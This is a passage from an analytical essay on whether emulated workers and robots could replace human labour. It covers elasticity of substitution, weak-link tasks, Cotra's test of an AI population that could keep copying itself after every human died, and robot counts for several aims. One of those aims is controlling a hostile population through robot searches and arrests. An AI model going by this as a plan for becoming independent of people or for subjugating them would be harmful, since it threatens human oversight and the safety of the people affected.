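| Also observing and moving around | 63.7% | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| Also handling objects in orderly places | 79.9% | 5.0 times | 25 times |

Robots that could work only in orderly places would therefore be worth more than any number of extra office workers. However, these shares are for the whole American economy, including haircuts and childcare, which a group maintaining computers could mostly do without. Such a group would need a lot of mining, manufacturing and construction, so the share of its work that can be done remotely is probably lower than the national figure.

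### Whether office work can replace physical work

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers began working remotely in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9 percent, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work altogether. Fitting his equation to data from 2008 onwards, he estimates σ at 12.9, though he warns against relying on the exact number. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other, which suggests a value of about 4 after correction for publication bias.

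The pandemic is poor evidence of how many people would still be needed. Accountants who worked from home in 2020 kept doing the same work and did not replace manual workers such as lorry drivers. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the others. It adds that large government spending also supported output that year.

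The reply's other objection is that the elasticity can fall as remote work becomes plentiful. Its example is an economy with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers, each of which needs both remote and physical work. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can easily replace one kind of work with the other. At first the economy seems very flexible, because customers buy more accounting as it gets cheaper. Eventually even the accountants run short of people to do their physical work. In one version, the elasticity starts near 10 and a thousandfold increase in remote work multiplies output by about 50. In another, with almost the same starting elasticity, output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level.

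A small group would reach that limit sooner than the imaginary customers would, because when it needs a pump, it can't use more accounting instead.

An elasticity below 0.5 may also be plausible. Barnett took 0.5 from research on how people trade off food against other goods. The reply cites studies of purchases between American industries, which find elasticities much closer to zero. At zero, Barnett's infinitely many engineers would add nothing.

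Emulated engineers could replace some manual workers by simplifying designs and coaching novices, but a better pipe connector would not reduce the work on pipes already installed. An elasticity of 0.5 or less therefore seems a better guide to a group's first few years than Barnett's figure of 10. It might rise later as the group replaced old equipment with its own designs.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so output stays limited even if all but a few tasks are done in unlimited amounts. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes their calculation that automating a third of GDP with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 50 percent. This result matches Barnett's pessimistic case but doesn't independently support it, because the calculation uses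 the same kind of equation, with almost the same share and an elasticity of 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti also studied how automation had affected American growth since 1950 and projected its effects forward. In their main simulation, faster automation makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would be with steady growth. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. In one of their scenarios, people keep doing a small set of tasks forever. Long-run growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, and labour's share of income rises towards 100 percent. A ruler who could hold wages down would avoid paying that share but would still face the limit on output.

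Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the weak links too. On this view, the disagreement is about how wide a range of tasks a single AI will be able to do. Jones and Tonetti's slow pace reflects a century in which engineers built a different machine for each task, but one very capable AI might learn many tasks at once. Emulations would be general-purpose from the start, but they would still need bodies able to do every task.

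Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, without which an economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level as the economy grows. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, moving goods and policing. Hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do everything, including physical work through machines, and concludes that they will take over every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption. If there is even one essential physical task that computers can never do at any cost, the economy always needs people, however much computing power it has.

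That is true, but it gives no idea of how many people. A single essential task might occupy six technicians or six million.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks that still need people would hold back growth much less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could move to that one.

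In a town with 100 workers, for example, five might do a job that machines can't. If machines take over the other 95 jobs and those 95 people retrain, all 100 can do what five did before. That is enough to support 20 times the output, even if the remaining job can't be done any faster. In general, if people must do a fraction f of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/f. But if the 95 displaced workers refuse to retrain or can't do the remaining job, output can't grow, however many machines the town has.

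This arithmetic is favourable for a government with a willing population. A small group that wants to depend on fewer people would need only the original five as long as output stayed the same, but it would need 100 again if it expanded output 20-fold.

Binder also expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, plus the extra time required for the first doubling. Copied engineers would make automation by then more likely, though the last tasks left would presumably be ones that many engineers had already failed to automate.

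Lee's argument about scattered jobs is a better objection. Binder's calculation treats labour as a single pool, but somebody has to be near a conveyor in Chile to free it when it jams. An accountant in Toronto who no longer has an office job can't spend twenty minutes doing that.

An economy might have 100,000 mines, power stations, factories and depots where two people must always be present. With holidays and sick leave, covering one post around the clock takes about 4.5 people, so the sites would need a minimum of about 900,000 workers, even if the machines hardly ever broke down. Keeping only one person at each site would halve that number, but many jobs, such as work on high-voltage equipment, are unsafe to do alone.

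Most of those workers would have little to do. If each site needed 30 hours of manual work a week, its two posts would provide 336. Production at the existing sites could grow elevenfold before any site needed a third post, as long as the extra work came when the workers on duty were free. Binder is therefore right that output can grow a lot without more workers, provided the growth comes from bigger sites rather than more sites, though Lee is right that the starting number of workers is large.

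The group could manage with fewer people if its sites could wait for help. The same 100,000 sites need 3 million hours of manual work a week, which would take about 80,000 people if they never travelled, or 160,000 if travelling took as long as the work. Spare machines would make the delays tolerable at most mines and factories, as spare pumps do in a data centre. A site that handles dangerous chemicals would probably still need its own crew.

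### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposes a stricter test of whether people are still necessary. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if, together with its machines, it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to do more than keep existing hardware running. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build the power stations and buildings the chips need. Over longer periods, they would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and protect themselves from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

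The definition also applies to emulations, except that a small group includes living people. The group's computers could pass Cotra's test while its living members still depended on farmers and surgeons.

Nobody knows how far today's AI is from passing the test. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agree that sustaining the current AI population probably takes tens of millions of people, though this is Cotra's guess and neither has counted them. Cotra asks how many people could die without affecting the AI, so the count of people needed has to include the whole crew of a copper mine that sells only 1 percent of its copper to data centres. A group with its own smaller mine would need fewer people, unless the original mine was already as small as was practical.

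Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it still needs over time. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because robots will be widespread but a few people will still be doing odd jobs. A group with its own supply chain could check by sending its workers home for a while, although a month-long test would miss machine failures that happen once every ten years.

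She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years of early 2026 and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at under 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

This gap arises partly because they expect companies to adopt new abilities at different speeds. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities and hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots. He accepts that production costs fall predictably as output grows, but thinks repair costs are harder to forecast.

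Cotra's forecast also covers routes that don't involve humanoids. Very intelligent AI might invent tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and she thinks it would be hard to show that this is very unlikely. There is less reason to expect such an invention from emulations of today's experts, who would be faster and more numerous than the originals but no cleverer, so her ten-year forecast is too optimistic for them. Lee's doubts are mostly about bodies and apply to emulations almost unchanged.

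Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's evidence falls between the two. They cite estimates that self-driving ability doubles about every 20 months, compared with every three to four months for AI's abilities in mathematics and coding. They expect robots to be widely used to handle objects in disorderly places between 2033 and 2038, and to do skilled trades after 2035. If they are right, Cotra's date of 2036 would require robots to take on the last essential trades soon after 2035.

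Lee and Cotra would look for different signs of progress. Lee would focus on humanoids. If companies keep improving specialised machines but make few humanoids, he would take that as evidence that people are still doing the last 1 to 5 percent of each job. Cotra would count any robot that took over part of the chain as progress, though she accepts that the final step may need humanoids or something stranger.

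### How good and how numerous the robots would have to be

The requirements differ greatly among the four kinds of independence: surviving a siege or strike, maintaining the computers indefinitely, expanding, and controlling a population. Emulations would supply the skill, so the requirements depend on the quality of the robots' bodies. The figures below are rough calculations from the speeds, prices and failure rates of existing machines.

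| Aim | What the robots must be able to do | Speed | Hours before failure or replacement | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an Abilene-sized campus for six months | Familiar repairs at one site | A sixth of human speed | 1,000 between failures | About 50, with 180 spares |
| Sustain today's AI indefinitely | Every repair in mining, energy, transport and chipmaking | A sixth of human speed | More than 6,000 of working life | About 32 million |
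| Double every year | The same, and building on new sites | A sixth of human speed or faster | At least 14,000 of working life | Doubling every year |
| Control a hostile country the size of East Germany | Searches, chases and arrests | Human speed | 1,000 between failures | About 94,000 |

Lasting six months is by far the easiest. If Abilene's computing power came from servers with eight H100 chips each, the campus would have about 125,000 servers. Two slow robots could look after 10,000 servers, so 25 robots could look after them all, and another 25 might be enough for pumps, breakers and doors. If each of these 50 robots ran for 20 hours a day and broke down every 1,000 hours, there would be about 180 breakdowns in six months. The group could replace every broken robot from a stock of 180 spares, which would cost $3.6 million at $20,000 each.

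Today's robots are probably close to good enough for jobs like replacing a pump. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that one humanoid model succeeded at 98 percent of its tasks in an Amazon warehouse, and that another company's robots loaded 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant with over 99 percent accuracy. Those jobs were repetitive and the robots were under software control. Replacing a pump is more varied, but an emulated technician could operate the robot, and the group could rehearse the job beforehand.

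Indefinite maintenance requires robots throughout the supply chain. If 20 million people sustain today's AI and two-thirds of them do physical work, robots would have to take over about 13 million jobs. If robots work at a sixth of human speed for 20 hours a day, each eight-hour job takes 2.4 robots, or about 32 million in all. If they worked as fast as people, just over 5 million would be enough. A smaller population of emulations would need fewer robots, but still enough to run at least one chip factory and its suppliers.

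A $30,000 robot working at a sixth of human speed must also last more than 6,000 hours to replace itself. For the number of robots to double every year, each would have to last about 14,000 hours, even if they only made more robots. Time spent on mines, power stations or data centres would raise that figure.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put the number of humanoids installed in 2025 at about 16,000, somewhat more than Cotra's rough figure for annual production. If production doubled every year from that level and no robots wore out, the total would pass 32 million in 2035, just in time for Cotra's forecast. If production doubled every two years, the total would not reach that number until about 2044. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes much faster growth, to more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation begins and hundreds of millions by the eighth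 year. It cites Epoch AI's assessment that production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year is plausible by 2030 if demand surges. Starting from 16,000 in 2025, production would have to double about every seven months to reach that range.

Emulations would add the most in disorderly places. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that robots under AI control typically succeed at 60 to 80 percent of tasks there, and that success falls by a further 20 to 50 percent in unfamiliar situations. They blame this mainly on software that can't adapt, whereas they think better motors, hands and batteries matter most for orderly work. An emulated plumber would still need a robot whose hands could fit behind the sink, but would adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen immediately. A group using emulations might therefore be able to automate repairs and building work some years before companies using AI could.

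Controlling a population takes far fewer robots than making chips does, but they have to be much better. A factory robot that drops a part can pick it up again, but a robot police officer that grips someone's neck by mistake may kill him. If each of 94,000 robots dealt with 100 residents a day, a success rate of 98.5 percent, which teleoperated arms have achieved at household chores, would mean about 141,000 failures a day. Even a rate of one serious error per million encounters would mean about nine a day. Police work also includes some fast, coordinated movement. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found no robots in commercial use for this kind of movement and don't expect any on a large scale before 2040.
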